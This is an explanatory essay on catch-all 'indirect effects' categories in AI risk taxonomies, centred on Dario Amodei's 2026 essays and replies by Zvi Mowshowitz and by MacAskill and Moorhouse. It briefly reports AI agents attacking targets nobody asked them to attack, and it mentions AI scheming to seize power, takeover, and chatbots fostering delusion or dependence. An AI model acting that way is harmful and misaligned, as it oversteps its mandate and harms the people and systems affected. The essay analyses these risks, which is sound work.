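# Indirect effects of rapid AI progress as a catch-all category in risk taxonomies

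## What a catch-all risk category is

A risk taxonomy sorts dangers into categories. Many taxonomies end with a catch-all category, under a heading such as "other" or "unforeseen", that covers everything the other categories do not. The others are named categories, each describing a particular kind of harm or a particular route to it, such as cyberattacks or engineered pandemics.

Writers on AI sometimes call the catch-all category "indirect effects". An indirect effect is a harm caused by changes AI brings to science, the economy or society, rather than by an AI system's own attack or failure or by someone's misuse of it. In January 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, ended a list of five dangers with such a category. The worry is that very fast progress could do damage nobody planned for, even if AI systems behave well and nobody misuses them.

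Whether a catch-all category is useful depends on what people use the list for. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) presents a database of risks taken from other lists, and the March 2026 version holds 1,725 risks from 74 documents. Slattery and colleagues expect developers to use its categories as a checklist in design reviews and as a guide to where controls should go. Regulators can use the categories to turn a vague legal word such as "harm" into definite cases, and auditors can build tests around them. Shared names also prevent some confusion about who is handling which risk. "Privacy" can refer to a model leaking its training data or a government watching its citizens, and a team working on one of these may do nothing about the other.

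*Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) describes the usual process of building a taxonomy as collecting the risks people have already identified, structuring them, and then checking the structure for gaps. The gaps are large. Slattery and colleagues sorted their material into 24 subdomains, which include only risks that had already been published. The average framework covered 8 of them, and the most comprehensive covered 20. Only 7% of frameworks mentioned risks from interactions between many AI systems. An organisation that planned its work around an average framework would have nobody assigned to two thirds of the subdomains.

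### Zero by omission

The basic argument for a catch-all is that the named risks can add up to less than the total risk. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a global catastrophe this century at 12%, independently of any list of risks. The analyst then lists loss of control over AI at 5%, an engineered pandemic at 3% and nuclear war at 1%. (These numbers are invented, and each catastrophe is counted once, under whichever cause occurs first, so that they can be added.) The three total 9%, so the remaining 3 percentage points, a quarter of the total risk, come from causes not on the list.

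Someone who sees only the three entries and takes them for the whole gives everything else a probability of zero. They can do this without saying so, just by splitting a budget in proportion to the entries. Loss of control then gets 5/9 of the money, about 56%, and everything off the list gets nothing. If the budget were split using the analyst's own total, loss of control would get 5/12, about 42%, and everything off the list would get 25%.

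A zero is also harder to repair than an ordinary bad estimate. Under Bayes' rule, the standard way of revising a probability in the light of evidence, the new probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E is

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E).

If P(H) starts at zero, the right-hand side stays at zero however well the evidence fits. In practice people do not behave like this. They notice the new danger and add a row. But the probability for that row has to come from somewhere, and without a catch-all the analyst must either cut the other entries or raise the total. With one, the new entry can draw on probability set aside for it:

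| Entry | First estimate | After someone identifies a new risk |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over AI | 5% | 5% |
| Engineered pandemic | 3% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 1% |
| The new risk | no entry | 1% |
| Everything else | 3% | 2% |
| Total | 12% | 12% |

With a catch-all category, an analyst need not raise the total risk estimate each time someone identifies a new danger. The discovery may still be a good reason to raise it if the new risk looks worse than anything the analyst had allowed for.

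This argument doesn't determine how large the last row should be. Some philosophers of science think nobody should put a number on it, because "none of the above" makes no predictions to test against the evidence. They don't set it to zero either. Their approach keeps the comparisons among named entries (loss of control remains five times as likely as nuclear war, whatever the last row holds) but gives up the total. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (2021) showed that an early formal version of this approach loses a guarantee of ordinary Bayesian learning, that beliefs will eventually merge with the true hypothesis. It also offered a repaired version that keeps a form of the guarantee. Leaving room for new hypotheses therefore doesn't by itself ensure that a learner will settle on the right one.

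The case for a catch-all is older than the current debate about AI. The philosopher John Leslie, in *The End of the World*, warned of a danger from "something-we-know-not-what", a nasty surprise from technology like the Antarctic ozone hole. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, wrote that "We need a catch-all category." Readers quoted both passages in the discussion under Dickens (2020), *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks*, which argues that undiscovered dangers may be worse than most of the known ones.

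One fair reply is that a list need not claim to be complete. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, studies six risks, says plainly that they are not exhaustive, and assigns them no probabilities. That list does not set the risks it omits to zero. They are set to zero later, when someone adds up the entries, divides a budget among them, or writes duties that cover only them. The original disclaimer does not help much at that stage, because it does not give the omitted risks an entry that can be counted or funded.

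A catch-all also makes a list exhaustive, meaning that every possible case falls under some entry. This is easy to achieve, even with a nearly useless taxonomy, such as one that divides catastrophes into "nuclear war" and "everything else".

### Unlisted, indirect and fast

Calling a catch-all category "indirect effects of rapid progress" conflates three properties that a harm can have separately. A harm may be missing from the taxonomy's list, affect people indirectly, or arrive quickly.

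Mistreatment of AI systems that turn out to be sentient is an example of a harm that is merely unlisted. Slattery and colleagues found AI welfare in only 3% of frameworks. But the harm would be direct, since operators would be doing it to the systems themselves, and it could continue at the same pace for decades.

A gradual decline in job quality over a generation of automation is an indirect harm, but it is slow and already listed. It is indirect because it reaches workers through the labour market and requires no malfunction or malicious actor. The repository has a subdomain for inequality and declining employment quality, within a domain of social, economic and environmental harms that appears in over 75% of the documents.

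Some risks involve speed but not indirect effects. An example is what Chin calls sudden loss of control, in which an AI system rapidly improves itself to superintelligence and takes actions that lead directly to catastrophe. This is also one of the best-known AI risks.

Each property calls for a different response. An unlisted harm can be added to the list, but listing it doesn't prevent it. Controls on the AI system itself may be unable to prevent an indirect harm. For wars that grow out of an AI race, Chin puts more weight on managing relations between states than on anything a developer could change in a model. Speed leaves institutions less time to react, even to dangers they foresaw. Of the three properties, only being unlisted puts a harm in the catch-all.

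Chin's scheme also helps define "indirect", because one of the seven dimensions it uses to code each risk is order. A first-order effect follows from the AI system or its use, while a second-order effect is an unintended consequence of a first-order effect. In Chin's illustration, mass unemployment caused by automation is first-order, and the political instability that follows is second-order. Of the six risks, Chin codes four as first-order (weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence, sudden loss of control and environmental damage) and only geopolitical conflict as second-order. Chin codes gradual loss of control, in which society comes to depend on AI until people have little say left, as "variable".

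"Second-order" and "indirect" are therefore related but not synonymous. Chin classes mass unemployment as first-order, but under the definition above it is an indirect effect because it reaches people through the economy. Chin also distinguishes a risk's order from whether it is an externality and whether it is non-linear. An externality falls on a third party who took no part in the activity, and it can be first-order, as with the carbon emissions of data centres. A non-linear risk, which some writers call structural, works through feedback loops and cascades in a complex system, and it can also be first-order. These classifications are one researcher's judgments, and Chin admits that the choice of dimensions is subjective.

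For each risk, Chin also fills in a hazard, an event that releases it and a consequence. This is easy for biological weapons, where the hazard is a capable model, the event is the release of an agent and the consequence is mass deaths. For geopolitical conflict, the hazard is an unstable international environment and the consequence is war, but the entry for the event reads "Could be triggered by any event". So even a second-order risk that is named on the list can lack a specific event linking hazard to consequence. This is probably part of why indirect harms so often end up in the catch-all, since people who build lists out of step-by-step scenarios have trouble writing one for them.

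### What a catch-all can hold

An unknown unknown is a risk that nobody compiling a list of risks has thought of. A known unknown is one they have thought of but whose likelihood or size they don't know. Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, made the two terms famous at a press briefing in February 2002, though people in American defence procurement were already using them in the late 1960s. Known unknowns often have their own named categories. Loss of control over AI, for example, is familiar to everyone in the field, but nobody knows how likely it is.

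In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord illustrates how much a list of risks can miss. He imagines asking the scientific establishment of 1930 to name the existential risks of the next hundred years, meaning the risks that threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Their list would have left out nuclear weapons, because nobody discovered fission until 1938, and engineered pandemics, because the first demonstrations of genetic engineering came in the 1960s. It would also have left out global warming, because the idea that people could warm the planet, which goes back to 1896, had little support before the 1960s.

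The 1930 list would thus have missed warming and fission for different reasons, and a catch-all category can cover both kinds of risk. It can include risks nobody has imagined, as with fission, and risks that someone has imagined but nobody has written up as a danger, which is roughly where warming stood. It can also include familiar risks that fit under no other heading.

Ord's table of risks has separate rows for "unforeseen" risks of human origin and for "other" risks. Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, says the "other" row covers dystopian scenarios, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens, and radical scientific experiments. Ord had thought of all five, and they have little in common except that none has its own row.

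Leftover categories in published work on AI vary in the same way. One of the earlier lists that Chin surveys, on increasingly agentic algorithmic systems, has an entry for "harms yet to be identified", which can only mean harms still missing from the literature. By contrast, Slattery and colleagues use an "Other" level when they code who causes a risk. It covers 21% of the coded risks, those where the cause was unclear or lay in the interaction between people and AI. All of these risks came from existing documents, so this "Other" cannot include risks nobody has thought of, and its size is no evidence of how much remains undiscovered.

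The way to shrink a catch-all category depends on what it contains. Redrawing the taxonomy's headings can make room for known risks that didn't fit elsewhere, while risks that people have only imagined must first be described. Among risks nobody has imagined, Dickens distinguishes dangers that are possible today but overlooked from those that will become possible only with future technology. More effort spent thinking about sources of risk might reveal the overlooked dangers, but it probably would not help predict the future ones. Ord thinks nobody can work on unforeseen risks directly, though a society that takes its future seriously may lower them anyway.

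Probabilities for named and unimagined risks also rest on different evidence. An analyst can estimate the risks from nanotechnology and dystopia separately and add the results. Unimagined risks can't be estimated individually, so any figure has to rely on something external, such as how often new dangers have appeared in the past. That record supports a large allowance for unimagined risks, but it gives no reason to think that aliens or returning microbes are likely.

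Some surprises belong in a named category rather than the catch-all. States had nuclear weapons from 1945, and people soon began discussing how these might end the world, but nobody thought of nuclear winter, the mechanism that might do it, until 1982 or 1983. A 1960 list that included nuclear war would have covered nuclear winter before anyone had thought of it. Stefan Schubert, commenting on Dickens's essay, suggested that few risks may be truly unknown because some named categories are broad enough to include much of what could happen. If he is right, part of the allowance for surprises belongs in the named categories.

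It can be hard to tell which risks those rows cover. Aird distinguishes five things that Ord's "unaligned artificial intelligence" might include, from a system that schemes to seize power to one that faithfully serves a malicious owner, and could not tell from the book which of them Ord had counted. If faithful service to a tyrant falls outside that row, it might belong with the dystopias under "other". Some of the remaining cases, such as AI systems that destabilise nuclear strategy as a side effect of working as intended, don't clearly fit any of the five "other" items. They are hardly unforeseen either, since Aird could name them, so the table could assign no probability to a known risk despite having two rows for leftovers.

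## Dario Amodei's fifth category, January 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei asks readers to imagine being the national security adviser to a major state, who must decide what to worry about when a new country appears around 2027. Its 50 million inhabitants are each far more capable than any Nobel laureate, statesman or technologist, and they think ten times as fast as everyone else. The country stands for what Amodei calls powerful AI, or a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". By this he means millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and works alone for days or weeks at a time. He thinks such a system could be one or two years away, or considerably further.

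The adviser's first worry is what the country wants, and whether it could dominate the world by force. Amodei calls these autonomy risks. If the country simply follows instructions, terrorists might hire some of its people to cause destruction, or a dictator or company that controls it might use it to seize power. If it threatens nobody and takes part in the world economy, it could still cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth among very few people. The last worry is indirect effects, because the country's inventions will change the world very quickly and some of the changes could be radically destabilising.

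Quartz wrote that the essay read like a threat assessment. That format suits the first four categories better than the fifth, because an adviser can ask about a hostile state's intentions or who might hire its mercenaries, but indirect effects have no adversary.

### If everything else goes well

In his section on indirect effects, Amodei supposes that people have dealt with all the earlier risks and begun to enjoy the benefits of AI. He expects those benefits to amount to a century of scientific and economic progress within a decade. He then asks what could still go wrong, and calls the section a "catchall for unknown unknowns", particularly harms that follow indirectly from good advances.

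This condition affects how much the category contributes to total risk. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 70% chance that people deal with the other four risks, and a 10% chance that indirect effects then cause a catastrophe. The category contributes 0.7 × 0.1, or 7 percentage points. If the chance of dealing with the other four is only 20%, it contributes 2 percentage points. Someone who expects humans to lose control of AI should therefore worry less about this category than Amodei does, even if they agree with everything he writes about it.

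The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is close to that position. In a reply also called *On The Adolescence of Technology*, he argues that a country of geniuses would immediately start improving itself, solving robotics and inventing further technologies. The point of no return would pass before anyone could study its effects over several years. He still answers the fifth question, and thinks the changes would be radically destabilising even in the best case.

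The condition is better read as a way to separate indirect effects from the other risks than as a prediction about which will come first. Nobody has solved the other four, yet some of the harms Amodei describes under the fifth heading have already begun. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, which leaves the economic and social impacts, so the condition is already partly met for current AI.

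Amodei's fifth category is narrower than the earlier definition of an indirect effect, which includes unemployment caused by automation. Amodei gives economic disruption its own category because he can describe it in some detail. In 2025 he predicted that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The fifth category covers the remaining indirect effects.

It is less clear that the category covers direct harms missing from his list. All five questions are about what the new country might do to everyone else, so people's cruelty to AI systems that turn out to be sentient has no obvious place among them.

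### Enhancement, dependence and purpose

The first of Amodei's three examples of what the category might contain is rapid advances in biology. A century of medical progress in a few years might greatly lengthen human life and let people raise their intelligence or radically modify their bodies. Amodei hopes this will go well, but efforts to make people smarter might also make them more unstable or power-seeking. He also mentions "uploads", human minds copied into software, but says only that he finds their risks disquieting.

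The second example is that AI might change human life in unhealthy ways, even if it attacks no one and no government uses it for oppression. Amodei thinks a lot could go wrong through "normal business incentives and nominally consensual transactions". He sees early hints in reports of AI psychosis (delusions that develop in conversation with a chatbot), suicides blamed on AI, and romantic relationships with AI systems. More capable systems might invent a religion and convert millions of people, or leave most people addicted to talking with them. A system might also watch someone's every move and tell them what to do and say. That person might have a good life by most measures, but without freedom or pride in accomplishment. Amodei says he could produce dozens of such scenarios with the creator of *Black Mirror*, a television series about technology going wrong.

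His third example is human purpose, which concerns life in general in a world with powerful AI rather than what particular systems do to particular users. Amodei is fairly hopeful. He thinks people can find meaning in stories and projects they love without being the best in the world at anything, if society stops tying self-worth to economic value. The risk is that society handles this transition badly.

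Amodei says an exhaustive list of unknown unknowns is impossible, but even a partial list is impossible, because giving an example of a risk means having thought of it. His three examples are therefore of the other two kinds of risk that a catch-all can hold. Loss of purpose, psychosis and unhealthy attachment to chatbots are familiar risks that fit under none of his other headings. New religions, uploads and badly enhanced people are risks that someone has imagined but that Amodei barely describes as dangers. The life run by a machine is also of the second kind. Mowshowitz points out that it reinvents "The Whispering Earring", a short story by Scott Alexander about an earring whose advice is always good and whose wearers stop thinking for themselves.

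Speed also matters less to the examples than the heading suggests. It is essential only to the biological example, in which many people might alter themselves before anyone had seen how the changes affected the first few over a lifetime. People can become dependent on chatbots at any pace of progress, and they would still have to ask what their work was for even if AI took fifty years to overtake them.

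Mowshowitz objects to two of the examples, one of which is loss of purpose. He says it is obvious enough to count as a "Known Known", and he is right that it doesn't belong under "unknown unknowns". The best reply is that loss of purpose is a known unknown, and that a catch-all can hold those too. The harm may be small if Amodei is right that people can find purpose in stories and projects, but it could be enormous if most people's self-respect depends on being economically useful. Still, a risk that everyone can already name could have its own heading and list of remedies, and filing it with the unknowns makes it look harder to prepare for than it is.

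Mowshowitz objects that the biology example follows a science fiction convention in which anyone who seeks an unnatural benefit must suffer for it. He says writers need the catch to have a story, and readers like it because it consoles them for growing old and dying. He adds that the alternative to longer life is a death rate of 100%. He also finds the worry more like science fiction than anything prominent from people more alarmed than Amodei. Amodei's own essay criticises some of those people for using language reminiscent of science fiction.

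Part of this objection is misdirected. Mowshowitz attacks the idea that longer life could make people unstable, whereas Amodei attributes the danger to making them smarter. Side effects are also common in medicine, and an intervention strong enough to raise intelligence might well change temperament too. But Amodei doesn't explain why this particular side effect should be expected, or why smarter people would want more power. Mowshowitz is objecting to this kind of specific drawback with no mechanism behind it. The example would be stronger if it relied only on the lack of time to observe long-term results.

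### Fewer defences than the other risks

Amodei's sections on the other four risks each include proposals under the heading "Defenses". The section on indirect effects has no such heading, and Amodei makes his suggestions there in passing.

| Category | What Amodei proposes |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Better training methods; inspecting the inner workings of models; monitoring and public disclosure; transparency laws |
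| Misuse for destruction | Safeguards that block help with bioweapons; transparency rules, then targeted laws; vaccines, air purification and other biological defences |
| Misuse for seizing power | Chip export controls; AI for the defence of democracies; limits on domestic surveillance and propaganda; an international taboo; scrutiny of AI companies |
| Economic disruption | Real-time data on jobs; steering businesses away from pure cost-cutting; support for employees; philanthropy; progressive taxation |
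| Indirect effects | Training models to serve users' long-term interests; using trustworthy AI to anticipate problems |

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. Those remedies are thinnest in the essay's treatment of indirect effects.

Economic disruption is also indirect and has one of the longest lists of remedies, so the reason can't be that nobody can address indirect harms. Governments can count lost jobs and replace lost income. Amodei's first suggestion for the labour market is to collect better data, and Anthropic already publishes an index of how people use its models at work. Researchers could measure dependence on chatbots in a similar way, but Amodei does not propose this.

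Amodei proposes addressing dependence through further work on the constitution of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, a document of values that the company uses in training. He wants models to have their users' long-term interests at heart, in a way that thoughtful people would endorse, and says this requires more than preventing a model from turning on people.

This remedy fits the harm, because a model can encourage a user who is withdrawing from friends to go out, which no outside regulator could do in the moment. But Amodei attributes the harm to normal business incentives, and a company that trains its model to end conversations loses revenue to one that doesn't. He recognises this problem in his section on bioweapons, where he says that the classifiers that block dangerous answers make up close to 5% of the total cost of running some Anthropic models. He worries that competitors will drop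 theirs to save money, and concludes that no single company can solve the problem by voluntary action. The same reasoning applies to addictive models, but the only remedy he offers for them is to train his own company's model differently. The constitution would also do little about enhanced humans or a general loss of purpose, since neither depends much on how a chatbot treats its user.

Amodei's other, broader remedy is for people to use AI to anticipate and prevent whatever else comes up, provided they trust it not to kill them, no oppressive government controls it, and it works on their behalf. He hopes this will happen but says it is not guaranteed. The plan has some appeal for unknown unknowns in particular, because a system that thinks faster than people do could also search for dangers faster. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse have examined the general case for leaving problems to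 future AI in more detail.

It works less well for unhealthy dependence. The fear is that a model will serve its users' interests in what Amodei calls a "subtly distorted way". Such a model would be a poor judge of whether people rely on it too much, and people who already rely on it would be badly placed to check. They would need other evidence, such as surveys of users' health and friendships over several years, and fast progress may not allow time for that.

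### Can an unspecified risk guide action?

Early in the essay Amodei says governments should intervene as surgically as possible, because regulation can destroy economic value, coerce people whose scepticism may turn out to be right, and make the original problem worse. He thinks there is a decent chance that much stronger action will eventually be justified, but that will depend on better evidence of imminent, concrete danger and on "enough specificity about the danger" to write rules that might work.

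A risk that nobody has thought of cannot meet either condition. Once someone describes it well enough to write a rule, it is no longer unknown and can have its own entry. Unknown unknowns can therefore never justify strong government action under Amodei's test, however large the risk.

A more general objection is that an unspecified risk cannot guide action. A regulator can test whether a model helps people make bioweapons because it knows what such help looks like, but it can't test for "something else". An unspecified risk also seems to support opposite policies equally well. Unforeseen harms might come from rapid progress, which is a reason to slow down, or from a disaster that a technology invented by AI would have prevented, which is a reason to speed up.

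This objection works against rules that forbid particular conduct, but it is much weaker against measures that gather information, give people more time or make damage easier to repair. A hospital can keep spare beds without knowing which diseases its patients will have. The claim that the dangers cancel out also assumes complete ignorance, but Amodei's category is mainly about harms from very fast change, and people generally find slow change easier to adapt to, whatever the change is.

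Amodei used similar reasoning in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) to explain why Anthropic had earlier supported transparency laws in California and New York. In 2023 and 2024, the company expected serious dangers but did not know exactly what form they would take. Detailed legislation might have imposed pointless duties and missed the most important risks. Anthropic therefore backed rules requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results and to report serious incidents, so that lawmakers could write more precise rules later.

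Waiting for specifics can mean acting too late. Amodei's June essay mentions the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. If dependence on AI becomes measurable only after most people are dependent, a government that waits to measure it will be trying to take away something its citizens can't do without.

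Harlan Stewart, whom Mowshowitz quotes, accuses Amodei of reversing the burden of proof. In 2023 Anthropic said it should act as though it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had sufficient evidence that it was not. In January 2026 Amodei asked for evidence of danger before much stronger action. A fair answer is that the 2023 statement was about Anthropic's own conduct, whereas the later passage is about what governments should force on everyone. Amodei says in the essay that a credible risk is enough for Anthropic to accept quite significant costs, but that regulation also imposes costs on people who don't believe in the risk. That answer would be more persuasive for indirect effects if he had named a cost that Anthropic would accept to reduce them.

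Amodei's legislative proposals leave out the fifth category. In June he asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, but only for risks from cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate those three. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, his November 2026 proposals would require tests for biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security.

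A closed list makes sense for decisions to block models, because officials who could block a model over unspecified dangers could block any model they disliked, and Amodei wants protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. But his June proposal also limits mandatory incident reports to the same four areas. The argument about abuse is much weaker for reports, since reporting an unexpected harm does not block anything. Under the proposal, a company that saw thousands of its users develop the same delusion would have no duty to tell anyone.

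The June essay also returns to two of the January examples. Amodei writes that purpose and meaning are ultimately more important than replacing lost income, but that society has to work them out and policy cannot address them directly. Policy can give society more time by slowing job losses and supporting the people affected.

In fields that AI speeds up, such as medicine, Amodei now worries more that regulators will hold back progress than that they will miss important risks. Drug candidates typically spend seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, and he wants agencies to prepare to accept AI simulations in place of some slow tests. This is compatible with the January essay, since curing a disease is different from raising intelligence, and he says he does not want a wave of unsafe drugs. But the reforms would remove delays in biology, his first example of a field where progress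 might go too fast, and he proposes them without distinguishing treatment from enhancement.

### Slowing down for other reasons

In January 2026 Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", although slower progress would be an obvious way to reduce harms caused by speed. He argued that if one company held back, others would build the technology almost as quickly, and that authoritarian states would carry on even if every democracy held back. He thought only a slight slowdown was possible. Democracies could deny those states advanced chips for a few years and use part of the resulting lead to build AI more carefully.

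Amodei (2026) went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He gave two reasons. First, progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

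Amodei's reasons for slowing the pace are the risks of loss of control, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption. He does not include unforeseen effects of progress. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* both list the uses he suggests for the extra time as operational excellence, alignment, interpretability, and testing and evaluation. These also concern the models and the companies that build them. He comes closest to the fifth category when he says that society must have a say in how people use AI and that pacing would leave more time for public deliberation.

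This omission is surprising because Amodei's own question about slowing down has a better answer for indirect effects than for alignment. He thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, since nobody could explain what to do with the time. Researchers could not learn much about controlling powerful models from the weak ones they had. Extra time helps alignment only if researchers have something useful to study, but it can help with indirect effects even without a plan, because courts, schools and families have longer to respond to each change.

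The effect of slowing down depends on how it is done, though. If a century of change takes a decade, each year brings ten years' worth of change. Spreading the change over twenty years would halve that rate, but starting a year later would leave it the same.

In November, Amodei proposed an initial waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to develop the next ones. Repeating the wait for each generation could slow AI progress. Anthropic's decision to postpone training its next model by at least six weeks might only delay progress without changing its rate. Under either measure, companies could still sell their existing models, so much of the effect on medicine, work and daily life could continue at the same speed.

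The September essay is hard to reconcile with the word "untenable", but Amodei kept much of his earlier reasoning. He still supports chip restrictions and says that pacing does not mean halting training. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) again called stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable. But he had become more willing to try coordination, including with authoritarian states as far as possible. This change also fits the test he set in January, since he asked for stronger action once he thought a particular danger had become concrete, and an unforeseen harm could not have changed his mind in that way.

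Some of Amodei's critics want to go much further, but they too appeal to a named risk. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman with a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI. Casar argues that such systems would be too powerful for humans to control.

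## MacAskill and Moorhouse on a century of change in a decade

Amodei expects AI to produce a century of progress in ten years. Ten months before his essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) defended that figure in detail in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They think that even if alignment succeeds, meaning that AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, people could still face decades' worth of hard decisions in a few years. They were replying to people who think everything depends on alignment, because humans lose control for good if it fails and AI solves every later problem if it succeeds.

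### From research effort to technological progress

Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, but AI research effort could grow much faster. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that the cost of running an AI model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, while the computing power available for running models grew 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would let the number of AIs doing research grow 25-fold a year. This has little effect on total research effort while AI does a small share of research. But once AI does as much research as people do, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think likely within two decades and possible much sooner, total research effort begins to grow at roughly the AI rate.

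MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument doesn't depend on the 25-fold rate lasting. In their conservative scenario, a shortage of electric power stops training runs from growing, and AI systems never improve their own software fast enough to keep progress accelerating. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.

More research effort does not bring proportionally more progress, so they use a standard equation from growth economics:

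growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. They set λ at 0.75 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling S raises the rate of progress by only 68%. They set β at 2.4 because the easiest discoveries come first. With these values, to make progress ten times faster, research effort must immediately rise 21.5-fold and then grow 40% a year to keep up with the rising difficulty. After ten years, it would be 21.5 × 1.4^10, or about 620, times its original level. In the conservative scenario, research effort reaches ten million times its original level, which they calculate is enough for more than 300 years of progress at the current rate.

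The argument is weakest for laboratory work. Drug trials take years however capable the researchers are, and some experiments can't start until others finish. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulated biology could supply a century's worth of progress even if medicine stood still. In a footnote they also try a harsher assumption, suggested by the economist Philip Trammell, in which extra researchers eventually have almost nothing useful to do but wait for results. Multiplying research effort by ten million then raises technological growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, about 13 times. That is still above the tenfold speedup needed to fit a century into a decade, but it ignores the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, and they concede that the case is no longer clear once this is included.

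The reply about averages also weakens the link between progress and danger. MacAskill and Moorhouse define "a century" as the amount of productivity growth a century would normally bring. A decade of astonishing advances in mathematics and no new medicine could meet that definition without bringing anything like the last century's mix of weapons, drugs and political movements. The calculation is therefore better evidence for a huge amount of change than for a century's worth of dangers.

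### Grand challenges

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a development a "grand challenge" if how people handle it makes a large difference to how well the future goes. Specifically, decisions about it must change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1% of the difference in value between immediate, painless human extinction and a civilisation in which everyone is perfectly moral and works together for the best outcome.

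Suppose, with invented numbers, that a surviving civilisation achieves on average 20% of that best outcome. A decision that cuts the chance of extinction by half a percentage point is then worth 0.005 × 0.20, or 0.1%, which just meets the threshold. The threshold covers more than existential risks. A technology that might let a totalitarian regime keep 1% of all resources for ever could count, although it would leave most of humanity's potential intact. Opportunities that people could waste also count. Nobody can measure either end of the scale, so the 0.1% mainly indicates how broad the category should be.

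They name nine groups of challenges:

- AI takeover
- highly destructive technologies, such as new bioweapons, drone swarms and much larger nuclear arsenals
- technologies that concentrate power
- technologies that let a group lock in its values
- AI agents and digital minds
- the governance of space
- new competitive pressures
- damage to society's ability to reason
- abundance, which people might fail to share or to use well

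Cruelty to sentient AI systems, which Amodei's list leaves out, belongs here under digital minds.

MacAskill and Moorhouse include a tenth heading, "Unknown unknowns", because most new technologies might be ones that nobody has imagined, and because new concepts are even harder to predict than new technologies. They mention consciousness, ethics and decision theory as subjects that people know they don't fully understand, and say a breakthrough in one of them could overturn how people think about the other nine headings. If researchers established that current AI systems were conscious, for example, some methods of controlling them might turn out to be abuses.

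MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine every new idea and invention of the century after 1925 arriving by 1935. In this scenario, physicists discover fission in mid-1926, and an atomic bomb test follows about 200 days later. The same few years bring digital computers, genetic engineering, the spread of fascism, the end of the European empires and the environmental movement. They use the scenario to show that people in 1925 could have prepared in some ways but could not have predicted many of the main challenges, even by trying hard.

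The example resembles Ord's question about what scientists would have listed in 1930, but it adds faster progress. At the normal pace, fission would have made a list of dangers written in 1925 obsolete after about fourteen years, but at ten times that pace it would have taken only about a year and a half. Just before each revision, a government that revised its list every two years would be using one as outdated as a twenty-year-old list at the normal pace.

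### When speed adds risk

MacAskill and Moorhouse think fast progress would significantly raise the annual risk of a global catastrophe for many years, though they say they are not arguing that it is worse than slow progress. The total risk could still stay the same. Suppose a century's technology consists of 100 developments, each with a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster whenever it arrives. (The numbers in the rest of this section are also illustrative unless attributed to a source.) The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%, whether the developments take a hundred years or ten. Each year of the fast decade is about ten times as dangerous, but there are a tenth as many years.

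Speed matters because technology can accelerate while people mostly can't. If people also thought, voted and negotiated ten times as fast, history would take the same course in less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to living through the last century's technological change while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. In their compressed history, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide on a reply to Khrushchev. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been "filled with far more risks".

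Institutions also have fixed schedules. The US Food and Drug Administration must announce advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, which may be why its meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine came almost a month after the trial results. Regulation and social norms already tend to fall behind digital technology, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a technology explosion to make this "pacing problem" ten times as severe.

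Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, gives a sense of the load. When a queue has settled into a steady state,

open problems = arrival rate × handling time.

| | Normal pace | Ten times faster | Ten times faster, with faster handling |
|---|---|---|---|
| New challenges a year | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Time to handle each | 5 years | 5 years | 6 months |
| Open at once | 5 | 50 | 5 |

Having fifty problems open at once instead of five does not by itself raise the total risk. If a problem's chance of causing a disaster is the same in every year that it stays open, the total risk depends on the combined number of years that the problems stay open. A hundred problems that each take five years to handle add up to 500 years of exposure, whether they arrive over a century or a decade.

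The total does rise if the extra load slows people down. Suppose governments can work on only five problems at once and each takes five years, so they finish one a year. At the normal pace they keep up. At ten times the pace, 100 problems arrive in a decade and governments finish ten, leaving about 90 waiting to be started. Little's law no longer gives a stable number because the queue keeps growing.

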